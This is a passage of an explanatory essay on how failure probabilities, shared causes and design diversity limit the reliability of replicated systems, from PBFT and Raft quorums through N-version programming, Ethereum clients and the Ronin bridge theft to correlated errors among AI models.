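Nine machines that each fail with probability 8 per cent are about as dependable as three that each fail with probability 1 per cent. If each of the worse machines costs a tenth as much, the bank pays less than a third as much for the nine as for the three. Frank and colleagues suggest using older hardware or spot instances, which are spare cloud machines that the provider rents out cheaply and can take back at short notice.

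For PBFT, they calculate consistency and liveness separately. The table shows the probability of losing each guarantee when p is 1 per cent.

| Machines | Quorum | Consistency not guaranteed | Liveness not guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 0.06% | 0.06% |
| 5 | 4 | 0.001% | 0.10% |
| 7 | 5 | 0.003% | 0.003% |
| 8 | 6 | 0.00007% | 0.005% |

Frank and colleagues find that adding a fifth machine to a system of four improves consistency by a factor of 42 to 60 but makes a loss of liveness 1.67 times as likely. If each machine fails with probability p, the binomial formula gives a consistency gain of roughly 0.6/p, which is 60 when p is 1 per cent and less than eight when p is 8 per cent. Five machines also protect consistency better than seven. Three lying machines are enough to endanger either system, but there are 35 possible groups of three among seven machines and only ten among five.

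The PBFT figures treat every failure as Byzantine, which is very pessimistic for ordinary hardware. If a machine had a 1 per cent chance of crashing but only a 0.01 per cent chance of sending false messages, the four-machine bank would lose its guarantee of consistency about once in 17 million periods, but it would still lose liveness about once in 1,700.

The calculations assume that machines fail independently, that each has a constant probability of failing, and that nobody replaces a failed one. Frank and colleagues acknowledge these simplifications, and their own evidence shows how much failure rates vary. In the slides for their talk, they cite annual failure rates from late 2024 of 1.06 per cent for one model of disk, 5.95 per cent for another and zero for a third. Disks at 15°C failed at a rate of 2.1 per cent a year, and those at about 32°C at 5.1 to 6.8 per cent. The cloud provider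 took back 10 per cent of spot instances within ten minutes and 55 per cent within a day. Nine cheap machines therefore save money only if the bank can replace a lost machine before the chance of losing another rises far above 8 per cent.

Failure rates that differ between machines are easy to put into the formula once measured, and a protocol could also use them. In a seven-machine Raft cluster where each machine has an 8 per cent chance of failing, replacing three machines with ones that have a 1 per cent chance raises the cluster's reliability only from 99.88 to 99.98 per cent, because Raft may still store a request on just the four less reliable machines. Frank and colleagues calculate that if every quorum had to include at least one of the more reliable machines, the data would survive with probability 99.994 per cent.

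The formula also ignores lost messages. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Distributed Consensus Network*, add a probability of loss for each link, which matters for wireless networks. Suppose a working Raft leader needs an answer from at least one of two followers, each of which is down with probability 1 per cent. Both are down in 0.01 per cent of attempts. If each request and each reply also has a 5 per cent chance of getting lost, the leader hears from neither follower in about 1.1 per cent of attempts. The leader can try again, so the usual result is a delay.

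### What more nodes can and cannot do

If each node fails independently with probability p, the fraction of faulty nodes tends to get closer to p as the number of nodes grows. Adding nodes therefore makes more than f faults less likely if p is below the fraction that the protocol tolerates, and more likely if p is above it.

The Chernoff bound, a standard inequality for independent events, gives the speed of the improvement. Let α = (f + 1)/n be the smallest fraction of faulty nodes that exceeds the limit. If p < α, then

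P(more than f faults) ≤ exp(−nD), where D = α ln(α/p) + (1 − α) ln((1 − α)/(1 − p)).

For a fixed α, the bound falls exponentially with n. With 100 nodes, f = 33 and p = 10 per cent, α is 0.34 and D is about 0.211, so the exceedance probability is at most exp(−21.1), or about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰. The exact value is about a tenth of that. The table shows what happens to a PBFT service as it grows.

| Nodes | f | p = 10% | p = 30% | p = 40% |
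|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 5.2% | 35% | 52% |
| 10 | 3 | 1.3% | 35% | 62% |
| 100 | 33 | 7 × 10⁻¹¹ | 22% | 91% |
| 1,000 | 333 | below 10⁻⁸⁷ | about 1% | over 99.99% |

When p is 30 per cent, it is below one third, but so close that the bank would need about a thousand nodes to reduce the risk of more than f faults to 1 per cent. When p is 40 per cent, the smallest arrangement in the table is the most dependable.

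Adding machines to a Raft cluster also makes it more likely to lose its majority when p exceeds one half. The slides by Frank and colleagues give an eviction rate for spot instances of less than 5 per cent between 4 pm and 4 am, but 60 per cent between 4 am and noon. At 60 per cent, three machines lose their majority with probability 65 per cent and nine machines with probability 73 per cent, so the cheap cluster that looked reliable on average would be least reliable in the morning.

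Probabilities such as 10⁻⁸⁷ follow correctly from the formula, but they are of little use for real machines, because some shared cause of failure, such as a faulty software update, will be far more likely.

### Failures that build up

A failure probability means little unless it refers to a stated period of time. If a machine fails at a constant rate λ and nobody repairs it, the chance that it has failed by time t is 1 − exp(−λt), which approaches 1 as t grows.

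Suppose the bank runs three machines, each with a failure rate of 4 per cent a year. Without repairs, the chance that at least two have failed is about 0.5 per cent after one year and 8.7 per cent after five. If the bank instead replaces a failed machine within a day, two machines are down at once only if a second fails that same day. The three machines together have 0.12 failures a year, and the chance that either of the other two fails the same day is 2 × 0.04/365, or about 0.02 per cent. Multiplying these gives a chance of roughly 1 in 38,000 per year that at least two are down at once, or 0.013 per cent over five years.

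Engineers who design storage systems do this more generally with Markov models. The states are the possible numbers of working machines. Failures move the system down a state and repairs move it up, each at a fixed rate. If μ is the repair rate, the mean time until two of three machines are down is

(5λ + μ) / (6λ²).

If repairs take a day on average, this mean is about 38,000 years. Among 38,000 such clusters, about one a year would exceed its limit, but the figure doesn't predict the life of any machine. If repairs take a week, the mean drops to about 5,500 years.

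Without repairs, the cluster lasts only 21 years on average, less than the 25 years for a single machine. Three machines are much safer in the first year, when a single machine has a 4 per cent chance of failing. But the cluster stops at the second failure, which is likely after a decade or two. Replication without repair is therefore useful for short missions, but over long ones it can be less reliable than a single machine.

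Frank and colleagues recommend that designers of consensus protocols learn from these storage models, though they point out that Markov models can't represent failures that depend on one another.

Repair also depends on someone noticing the fault, which is hard while a Byzantine node still follows the protocol. Castro and Liskov addressed this in their later version of PBFT with proactive recovery. Each replica periodically restarts from a clean copy of its software and checks its state against the others, whether or not anything seems wrong. The limit f then applies to the faults that accumulate between recoveries, rather than over the life of the system.

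If each of four machines has a 4 per cent chance per year of developing a hidden fault, the probability that two or more are faulty after five years is 15 per cent. If each machine recovers once a month, the probability that two are ever faulty together in those five years falls to about 0.4 per cent.

A machine can't vote while it restarts for recovery, so in a four-machine service the other three must all work until it returns. Recovery also removes a fault without removing its cause, so an attacker who got in through a software flaw can use the same flaw again.

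### When the fault model is wrong

So far the only question has been how many nodes fail. The proof also depends on how they fail. In 1992 David Powell introduced the term assumption coverage for the probability that the assumptions behind a guarantee hold in operation. If A stands for all of them together, including the limit f, the chance that the service fails is

P(failure) = P(failure | A) × P(A) + P(failure | not A) × P(not A),

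and therefore

P(failure) ≤ P(failure | A) + P(not A).

A correct proof can reduce the first term to zero, but it does not change the second. If the probability of more than f faults is 0.06 per cent, the proof cannot support a claim that the failure probability is below 0.06 per cent.

A milder assumption about faults needs fewer machines but is more likely to be false. Everything that satisfies "nodes fail only by crashing" also satisfies "nodes may do anything", so the second assumption always has at least as much coverage. Even so, *Matching Distributed System Models to Reality* (Powell, 2004) uses an example to show that a designer should not always assume the worst.

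In his example, messages arrive on time, a machine fails once in five years on average, and a mission lasts ten hours with no repairs. A system designed for crashes needs f + 1 machines and fails if even one machine fails in any way other than crashing. A system designed for arbitrary faults needs 3f + 1. The table shows his model's expected number of system failures per billion missions for different shares of machine failures that are crashes.

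| System | 99% crashes | 99.9% | 99.99% | 99.9999% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 machines, one crash | 4,600 | 510 | 98 | 53 |
| 3 machines, two crashes | 6,800 | 680 | 68 | 0.7 |
| 4 machines, one arbitrary fault | 310 | 310 | 310 | 310 |
| 7 machines, two arbitrary faults | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

A single machine would fail about 228,000 times. Four machines that tolerate one arbitrary fault are safer than two that tolerate one crash if fewer than about 99.94 per cent of failures are crashes. Above that, the two machines are safer as well as cheaper, because there are fewer of them to fail.

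The second row shows that adding a third machine makes the system worse when 99 or 99.9 per cent of failures are crashes. Tolerating more crashes helps very little in those cases, and the third machine adds another chance of the one kind of fault that the system can't handle.

Designers can also raise the coverage of an assumption. Powell describes GUARDS, a computer architecture for spacecraft, railways and nuclear propulsion, which can run with four machines that may fail arbitrarily, three that authenticate their messages, or two that check themselves and stop when they find an error. For the two-machine version, designers must show that the self-checking hardware works.

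Timing assumptions have coverage too, and it can be low because every message could violate them. Suppose one message in a billion arrives late, and a service sends 1,000 messages a second for ten hours. That is 36 million messages, and the chance that at least one is late is about 3.5 per cent. A protocol that assumes every message arrives on time must in practice tolerate some late ones, or its guarantee is weak no matter how few machines fail.

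A protocol that works under either assumption A or assumption B has coverage at least as high as the more likely assumption would give alone. Powell gives the usual rule for this combined coverage, P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B).

A proof can be equally valid for configurations with very different probabilities of exceeding its fault limit. *Quantifying the reliability of proven SPIDER group membership service guarantees*, by Latronico, Miner and Koopman, studies a service that keeps track of which nodes are working in SPIDER, a fault-tolerant architecture for safety-critical systems. The paper models 12,600 configurations and calculates the probability of exceeding the assumed maximum number of faults during a one-hour mission. The probability ranges from less than 10⁻¹¹ to more than 10⁻³, so only some of the configurations would be reliable enough to fly.

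### What testing can establish

All of these calculations need a value for p, and for ordinary hardware it can come from records of past failures. For a new program, the obvious source is testing. Suppose it passes N independent trials without a failure. If its failure probability is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)ᴺ. Setting that equal to 5 per cent gives the upper bound with 95 per cent confidence:

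p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N.

Three hundred trials without a failure therefore support a claim that the failure rate is at most 1 per cent, and three million support a claim of at most one in a million. This holds only if the trials resemble real use and someone would recognise a wrong answer.

This is adequate for many purposes, but not for aircraft controls. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a requirement of at most one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. A system that just meets it fails once in 10¹⁰ hours on average. Waiting for one failure would take about 1.1 million years with a single copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running in parallel. A failure-free test that showed with 95 per cent confidence that the system met the requirement would take three times as long.

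They also consider whether finding and fixing bugs can provide a shortcut. In an earlier experiment by Nagel and Skrivan, one program's failure rate fell from 98 per cent of inputs to less than 0.1 per cent as the programmers removed six bugs. If the trend continued, the program would reach the required failure rate once they had removed 23. But each successive bug causes failures less often, so at ten inputs a second, finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years.

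Replication seems to be a better way to establish a very low failure rate. Suppose three independently written versions of a program vote on each result, and each fails on one run in a million. Establishing that rate for each version would take three million runs without a failure, or 35 days at one run per second. If the versions fail independently, two or more fail together on about 3p² = 3 × 10⁻¹² of runs, or about 10⁻⁸ an hour. About a month of testing therefore appears to establish a failure rate that would otherwise take tens of thousands of years to establish.

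The assumption of independence is itself untested. Butler and Finelli show that without it, the failure probability for the same hour could be anywhere from zero to about 1 per cent. Suppose each version fails once in 10,000 hours, and two fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing has only an 8 per cent chance of revealing a joint failure. Someone who saw none and assumed independence would calculate a failure rate of 3 × 10⁻⁸ an hour, more than 300 times too low. Testing can rule out this error only by observing joint failures directly, which takes as long as testing the whole system.

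Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, similarly conclude that the dependability levels required of critical software are often near or beyond the state of the art, and are usually harder to demonstrate than to achieve. A Bayesian calculation helps explain why. If every failure rate seems equally plausible at the outset, and a system then runs for T hours without failing, the probability that it runs for another t hours without failing is T/(T + t). After a year without failure, the chance of a second is only 50%. Anyone much more confident than that must have other evidence, such as knowledge of the design or experience with similar systems.

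According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for validating software at the standard's most demanding level, but also states that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

The amount of testing needed depends on how often the software receives input. If a program receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's requirement of a 10⁻⁹ failure probability over ten hours needs only 1.3 years of testing. Few real-time control systems receive input so rarely. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that software reliability can be quantified in at least one meaningful case, and that engineers who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. He doesn't think quantifying it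 will be practical in every case, so the disagreement is mainly about when it is worthwhile.

The bank can use testing to support a p of 1 per cent, or even one in a million, but usually not the much smaller probabilities that the binomial formula produces from it. Those depend on the formula's assumptions, which may be wrong. Strigini (2025) observes in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* that expensive analyses claiming that accidents are sufficiently improbable are "so often wrong". If an analysis has a one in a thousand chance of containing a serious error, its result of 10⁻⁹ adds almost nothing to the bound on P(failure), because P(not A) is a million times larger.

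### Attackers don't have a failure rate

A measured failure rate reflects how often the environment happens to trigger a fault, so it doesn't predict how often an attacker will trigger one deliberately. For example, a flight program that handles ten inputs a second and fails on one input in 360 trillion would meet Butler and Finelli's requirement, but an attacker who knows that input could send it on the first day and as often as they like.

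Past break-ins are also a poor guide to future ones. The number last year depended on what the service was worth to attackers then, which flaws they knew of and how hard they tried. If the bank starts holding ten times as much money, its attackers may behave differently, even though its hardware will fail at the same rate. Attackers can also wait. One who needs two machines out of four can take over the first, leave it running normally for a year, and act only when he has the second, so the recorded failure rate would be zero until then.

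Frank and colleagues suggest that operators could nevertheless assign probabilities to malicious faults, based on threat analysis and their trust in each participant. A partner with a long-standing contract would get a lower probability than a member from an enemy state. This may well be a sensible way to rank participants, and better than treating them all alike, but the probabilities would be judgements, and multiplying them as if they were independent frequencies overstates their precision. An attacker who learns which nodes the protocol trusts most also has a reason to attack those first.

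One proposal by Frank and colleagues mixes up the two kinds of probability. They call it overkill that PBFT with 100 nodes waits for 34 requests before it changes leader. They argue that if p is 1 per cent, a random group of five already includes a correct node with a probability of ten nines, since the chance that all five are faulty is 0.01⁵. However, the nodes that request a new leader are not a random group. Any five faulty nodes among the 100 can all send requests at once. Even with independent faults, the chance that at least five of the 100 are faulty is about 0.3 per cent, some 30 million times higher than 0.01⁵.

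Random choices can help against an attacker if the protocol makes them after the attacker has chosen his nodes. *Probabilistic Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Avelãs, Heydari and colleagues, 2024) presents ProBFT, a protocol in which each node sends its votes to a random sample of the others. A cryptographic function picks the sample, so a dishonest node can't choose who receives its votes or predict where honest nodes will send theirs. With 100 nodes, a node may need only 20 matching votes to proceed, compared with 67 in PBFT. Two quorums are no longer guaranteed to overlap, but they do with high probability, and the chance of a consistency violation shrinks exponentially with the square root of n.

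Those odds apply only if the attacker must pick his nodes before the protocol starts and can't delay messages according to who sent them. Avelãs and colleagues think these limits are realistic for many applications, particularly where dishonest nodes risk punishment. They still assume that fewer than a third of the nodes are Byzantine. Random sampling makes it unlikely that those nodes can cause a split, but it doesn't affect how many nodes an attacker takes over.

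## How do shared causes change that probability?

A shared cause can make it much more likely that more than f nodes fail together, and adding nodes may not help. If one faulty update stops every machine the bank owns, it makes no difference whether the bank has four machines or a hundred.

Shared causes do not weaken the proofs, since a Byzantine proof already allows one attacker to control and coordinate all f faulty nodes. If two of seven machines crash because they share a power supply, PBFT works just as well as if they had crashed for unrelated reasons. Independence matters only for estimating the probability that more than f nodes are faulty.

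The proof requires only that the number of faults stay within the limit f, not that faults be independent, but the literature is often unclear about this. Frank and colleagues write that protocols with a fixed limit implicitly assume independent faults, and Castro and Liskov list independence among the assumptions of PBFT. Castro and Liskov want independence so that an attacker who has broken into one machine can't use the same method on the others, which makes it more plausible that the limit will hold.

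### A floor that replication cannot lower

Suppose each of the bank's four machines has a 1 per cent chance of failing. If they fail independently, the chance of more than one failure is about 0.06 per cent, as the binomial formula showed. Now suppose that a tenth of each machine's failures come from a cause that stops all four at once. This cause occurs with probability 0.1 per cent, and each machine also fails independently with a probability of about 0.9 per cent. The chance of exceeding the limit is then roughly

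0.1% + 0.05% = 0.15%.

Each machine is exactly as reliable as before, but the system is two and a half times as likely to exceed its limit.

Reliability engineers call this the beta-factor model. If p is a machine's total failure probability and β is the share of it that comes from the common cause, then

P(more than f faults) = βp + (1 − βp) × B,

where B is the binomial probability of more than f faults when each machine fails independently with probability (1 − β)p / (1 − βp). More machines can reduce B, but they don't affect βp. The table gives the results for p = 1 per cent and the usual Byzantine limits.

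| Share of failures from the common cause (β) | 4 machines | 7 machines | 100 machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.059% | 0.003% | practically zero |
| 1% | 0.068% | 0.013% | 0.010% |
| 10% | 0.148% | 0.102% | 0.100% |
| 50% | 0.515% | 0.500% | 0.500% |

With β at 10 per cent, going from seven machines to a hundred hardly changes the probability that the system exceeds its limit. Keeping seven machines and reducing β to 1 per cent lowers that probability by a factor of almost eight.

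β is much harder to measure than p. In a thousand periods, the four machines would have about 40 failures in total, four of them probably from a single shared event. Forty failures are enough to estimate p reasonably well, but one shared event is almost no basis for estimating β, and there could easily be none. At the highest levels of reliability, testing can't supply the missing data, and Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, consider the subjective arguments for independence too weak to make it an axiom.

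A cause does this damage if it reaches more than f machines. The bank can therefore place seven machines in four buildings, with at most two in each, so that a fire in one building affects no more machines than the limit of two. With four machines and a limit of one, each machine needs its own building. The same precaution applies to power supplies, administrators and software.

*The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026) applies this reasoning to groups of AI reviewers. If three approvals are enough and three reviewers rely on the same outdated data, one fault can get a bad decision approved. Adding reviewers doesn't help unless the number of required approvals also rises.

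Machines can also fail together even when no single event stops them all. Suppose each machine has a 0.5 per cent chance of failing in nine periods out of ten and a 5.5 per cent chance in the tenth, during a heatwave. The average is still 1 per cent, and within any one period the machines fail independently. Yet the chance that at least two of the four fail is 0.18 per cent, three times the chance under constant conditions. Littlewood's *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* describes the general effect, in which a system is less reliable than independence would suggest if conditions change the failure probability of similar components.

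More machines do help in this case. Even during the heatwave, a system of 100 machines has practically no chance of 34 failures, because 5.5 per cent is far below one third.

Frank and colleagues give examples of such dependence. Disks exposed to similar temperatures or vibration tend to fail in similar patterns, and faults cluster around software updates, such as the 2024 update from the security company CrowdStrike that crashed Windows computers around the world.

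### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Copies of a program also share its bugs, but they don't always fail together, because some bugs appear only when the computer is in an unusual state. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, cite records from Tandem computers, which ran two copies of the same software loosely in step. The second copy kept the system working through 82 per cent of the software failures. But if a bug depends only on the input, every copy that receives that input will fail.

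In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system chooses an output by vote. This protects against bugs only to the extent that the versions fail on different inputs.

The best-known test of this is Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. The program reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version first had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the tests wouldn't remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program,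 which had already run on several million test cases.

Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1 per cent of the inputs. Knight and Leveson estimate that a million such inputs correspond to about 20 years of use.

However, 1,255 inputs each caused at least two programs to fail. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would imply about 126 such inputs. They would also imply less than one input on which three or more programs failed, but there were 704. Two inputs each caused eight programs to fail.

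One program from Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and one from Irvine failed on all of them. If their failures had been independent, the two programs would probably never have failed on the same input. They came from different universities, so where the programmers studied doesn't explain the shared failures.

Some of the programmers made the same mistakes. Four of them compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not after rounding. More than one programmer tested whether three points lie on a line by checking for an angle of zero, and forgot that the angle can also be 180 degrees. One program with this fault failed 231 times. Another failed only 37 times because it used the faulty test differently, but the first program also failed on all 37 of those inputs.

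Voting still made failures much rarer. In an average group of three programs, a majority failed on about 40 inputs in a million, compared with 700 for an average single program. If the programs had failed independently, the majority would have failed on about one. Littlewood and colleagues warn that some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some of the single programs, so a customer who buys one particular group can't rely on the average.

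A vote among all 27 programs would have been right on every one of the million inputs, since no more than eight failed together. Eight is also the most Byzantine faults that 27 nodes can tolerate, so a PBFT service with one version on each node would have reached its limit on two inputs but never exceeded it. However, few organisations could afford to write a program 27 times.

### The dispute over the experiment

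Algirdas Avizienis, whose UCLA group had developed N-version programming, rejected the result, as did several of his former students. They argued that Knight and Leveson had tested a casual classroom process rather than the proper method, and that a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. They also said their own later experiment, with six programs in six languages, had produced different results.

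In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answer that the UCLA group never tested for independence. The group had counted identical faults in the programs, but different faults can also make two programs fail on the same input, as Knight and Leveson had often seen in their own data. They add that the published failure rates from earlier UCLA experiments were much higher than theirs, so it is hard to blame their result on poor programs. They concede that the comparison may be unfair to one of those experiments, which might have used unusually difficult inputs.

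The strongest evidence on their side comes from a repeat of the experiment, described in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. A group led by Dave Eckhardt of NASA, which included John Kelly, one of the critics, collected the same kind of data from 20 programs, using a development method close to that of the UCLA study. According to Knight and Leveson, this group also found that the programs did not fail independently. Voting helped here too, as an average group of three programs failed on 0.02 per cent of inputs, compared with 0.6 per cent for an average single program.

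Mark Joseph, another former student, argued that Knight and Leveson should not have counted every case in which a majority of programs failed, because voting gives a wrong result only if a majority produce similar wrong outputs. Knight and Leveson replied that by this standard, a program that always aborted would be perfectly reliable. This is a good answer for a flight computer, which must keep producing commands. It is less convincing for the railway signals in the Gothenburg area, which turn red if two programs disagree. Wrong answers from both programs can endanger a train there only if they match; otherwise they delay it.

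Both sides sometimes overstate what Knight and Leveson claimed. Their experiment shows that separate development doesn't guarantee independent failures. We can't use it to predict how strongly the failures of other programs will be correlated, because its programs were short (327 to 1,004 lines), they all solved the same problem, and most of the programmers had little professional experience.

### Why separate teams fail on the same inputs

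Eckhardt and Lee (1985) explain in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* that programs can fail together even if the programmers never influence each other, because some inputs are harder than others.

Imagine all the teams that might write the bank's interest program, and let θ(x) be the fraction of them whose program would fail on input x. If the bank picks two teams at random, both programs fail on x with probability θ(x)². For any *given* input, the failures are therefore independent. But the bank doesn't know which input will arrive next, so it has to average over all of them:

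P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

Assuming independence means leaving out the last term, the variance of θ. Since a variance can't be negative, two programs on average fail together at least as often as independence predicts. The actual and predicted rates are equal only if every input is equally hard.

For example, suppose one request in a hundred involves interest for 29 February, and a tenth of the teams handle that date wrongly. All teams handle everything else correctly. An average program then fails on one request in a thousand. Two programs fail together on one request in 10,000, rather than the one in a million expected if their failures were independent. This is because a program fails only when the request involves 29 February, so one program's failure raises the chance that the other fails from 0.1 per cent to 10 per cent.

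Littlewood and colleagues give a more extreme example with only five possible inputs. An average program fails with probability 0.0058, and two programs fail together with probability 0.0037, more than a hundred times the 0.000034 expected if they failed independently. When the first program fails, the second also fails almost two thirds of the time.

Eckhardt and Lee also apply their model to larger groups of programs. In one example, an average program fails on two inputs in 10,000, and the hardest inputs cause only 10 per cent of programs to fail. If the programs failed independently, five versions would be enough to bring the failure probability of a majority vote below one in a billion, but under the model 17 are needed. These figures are illustrative, because Eckhardt and Lee had no data on how difficulty varies between inputs and chose a distribution that seemed reasonable.

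The failure probability again has a floor if some inputs cause more than half of all programs to fail. On such an input, a larger group is *more* likely to reach the wrong majority. As the number of versions grows, the failure probability approaches the probability of receiving such an input, plus half the probability of receiving one on which exactly half the programs fail. In another of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, the failure probability can never fall below five in a million. They also give a case where seven versions are better than fewer or more, because extra versions reduce failures on the easier inputs but increase them on the hardest ones.

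### Making the teams work differently

Eckhardt and Lee assume that all teams come from the same population, so that the same inputs are hard for everyone. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, ask what happens if the customer makes the teams use different methods. Each method then has its own difficulty function, and the formula becomes

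P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. If the inputs that are hard for method A tend to be easy for method B, the two programs will fail together less often than independent ones. Suppose teams using method A sometimes mishandle 29 February, while teams using method B always get the date right but sometimes round very large balances wrongly. The two programs can fail together only on a request that involves both 29 February and a very large balance.

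Mixing methods is useful even if nobody knows which inputs are hard for which method. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality implies that the probability of a mixed pair failing together is at most the geometric mean of the probabilities for two A programs and for two B programs. So if the two methods are about equally good, mixing them can do little harm on average.

It is hard to find methods that differ in the right way. Using different programming languages may not be enough, since a programmer who thinks that comparing cosines is the same as comparing angles will make that mistake in any language. Knight and Leveson similarly criticize the six-language experiment at UCLA. Its 64-page specification prescribed so many algorithms and intermediate results that the designs were, in their view, practically identical.

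Separate teams can also share a mistake in the specification, and keeping them apart can make such a mistake harder to find. According to Littlewood and colleagues, Boeing decided against diverse software for its 777 because it would have restricted communication between software and system engineers, which is an important protection against errors in the requirements. Airbus did use diverse software in the A320, though the aircraft's safety certification did not depend on the diversity. No one has published enough data to show which company made the better choice.

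Cost has always been the other main obstacle to N-version programming. According to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), people have begun experimenting with it again now that language models write programs cheaply, although versions from similar models might well share mistakes, as the students' programs did.

### Shared software in operation

Most replicated services run the same software on every node, so an attack that works on one node may also work on the others. Frank and colleagues mention Azure Confidential Ledger and Signal's key recovery service, which both protect their machines with special security hardware. Researchers have repeatedly found flaws in such hardware, and each new flaw may expose every machine that uses the hardware.

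Using different operating systems can reduce this risk. In a 2011 paper, Miguel Garcia and colleagues compared about 15 years of public vulnerability reports for 11 operating systems and found that several combinations had few vulnerabilities in common. A count of reported flaws is only a rough guide, though, because one shared flaw is enough if it lets an attacker take over the machines, and an attacker can also use different flaws in different systems.

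Ethereum is the largest practical example of N-version programming. Several teams have written their own node software, called clients, from the same public specification. The damage a bug can do depends on the share of deposited money belonging to nodes that run the affected client. As with ordinary crashes, a bug halts finality if it stops nodes with more than a third of the deposits. If it makes nodes with more than two thirds of the deposits accept an invalid block, they can finalise that block on their own, leaving the nodes with correct software on the other branch.

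The May 2023 finality delays began when two clients, Prysm and Teku, became overloaded while processing outdated votes. So many of their nodes dropped out that the network twice stopped finalising blocks, for about 25 minutes one day and about an hour the next. Other clients handled the same votes and kept the chain growing.

In December 2025, outdated votes overloaded Prysm again, and participation fell to about 75 per cent. This time the network kept finalising blocks, because the remaining nodes still held more than two thirds of the deposits. If the same bug had affected a client with 40 per cent of the deposits, finality would have stopped.

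Separately written clients can still fail together if they share a configuration mistake. In February 2025, Geth, Nethermind and Besu all had the wrong address for an important contract in their settings for Holesky, an Ethereum test network. They accepted an invalid block that two other clients rejected. Most of the network followed the invalid branch, and restoring finality took about two weeks.

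### Nine keys and one company

Nodes can also share an owner, as the March 2022 theft from Ronin showed. Ronin is a blockchain built for the game Axie Infinity, and a "bridge" let players move money between it and Ethereum. The bridge had nine validators, nodes that sign deposits and withdrawals, and any five of them could approve a withdrawal.

If each of the nine validators independently had a 1 per cent chance of having its key stolen, the chance of losing at least five keys would be about one in 82 million. But Sky Mavis, the company behind the game, ran four of the validators, so an attacker who broke into the company needed only one more key. If the break-in and the theft of each of the other five keys independently had a 1 per cent chance, the probability of losing at least five keys would be about one in 2,000.

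Even this is too optimistic, because the attacker could also use the fifth key. ITPro's *Cyber attackers' NFT blockchain heist nets hundreds of millions in stolen cryptocurrency* reports that a partner organisation, Axie DAO, had given Sky Mavis access to its validator in November 2021. The partners revoked most of this access a month later, but the attacker used what remained to obtain the fifth signature. In effect, one successful break-in was enough to defeat a rule that required five of nine signatures.

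According to Ronin's *Back to Building*, the attacker took 173,600 ether (Ethereum's currency) and 25.5 million USDC (a digital currency tied to the dollar). The validators' signatures were genuine, so the bridge treated the withdrawals as valid. Ronin's *Community Alert* reports that the company discovered the theft only six days later, when a user complained that he could not withdraw 5,000 ether.

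Fortune (2022) reported that Sky Mavis would raise the requirement to eight of nine signatures and add more validators over time. With eight signatures required, the attacker would have needed three more keys. But the bridge would also stop working if more than one validator went offline, so as long as Sky Mavis ran four of the nine, an outage at the company would be enough to stop all withdrawals. To protect both the money and access to it, the bridge needed more independent owners as well as more signatures.

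## How independent are the errors of different AI models?

AI models from different companies fail on the same questions far more often than they would by chance, and they often give the same wrong answer. Recent measurements suggest that a panel of 9 to 17 models is equivalent to only about two or three independent voters. Some combinations beat their best member, but picking models from different companies isn't enough to ensure this.

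Knight and Leveson had to recruit students to test whether separately written programs fail on the same inputs. This test is much easier to run on language models because public leaderboards already record how hundreds of them answered the same questions.

### How to measure shared errors

Counting how often two models agree is misleading, because accurate models agree whenever both are right. Suppose two models each answer 90 per cent of questions correctly and their errors are independent. They are both right on 81 per cent of questions and both wrong on 1 per cent, so their results match on 82 per cent. If each model were only 50 per cent accurate, their results would match on only 50 per cent.

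A measure called error consistency subtracts this chance level:

k = (observed matches − expected matches) / (1 − expected matches)

If the two 90 per cent models match on 94 per cent of questions, k is (0.94 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.67. A value of zero means their errors overlap only as much as they would by chance, and a value of one means they always fail together.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) refines error consistency. The new measure counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement, whereas error consistency counts them as a match. It also uses the probability that a model assigns to each option, so two models that narrowly favour different options no longer count as disagreeing completely.

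*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong option on questions that both get wrong. With four options, two models choosing at random among the three wrong ones would agree one third of the time. This measure leaves out how often both models are wrong, but it matters for voting because a wrong answer can win only if enough models give it.

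### More accurate models err more alike

Kim and colleagues applied their measure to two leaderboards. For 71 models and 14,042 questions on Stanford's Helm leaderboard, two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent by chance. For 349 models and 12,032 questions on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, the figure was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent by chance. (Most of those questions have ten options.)

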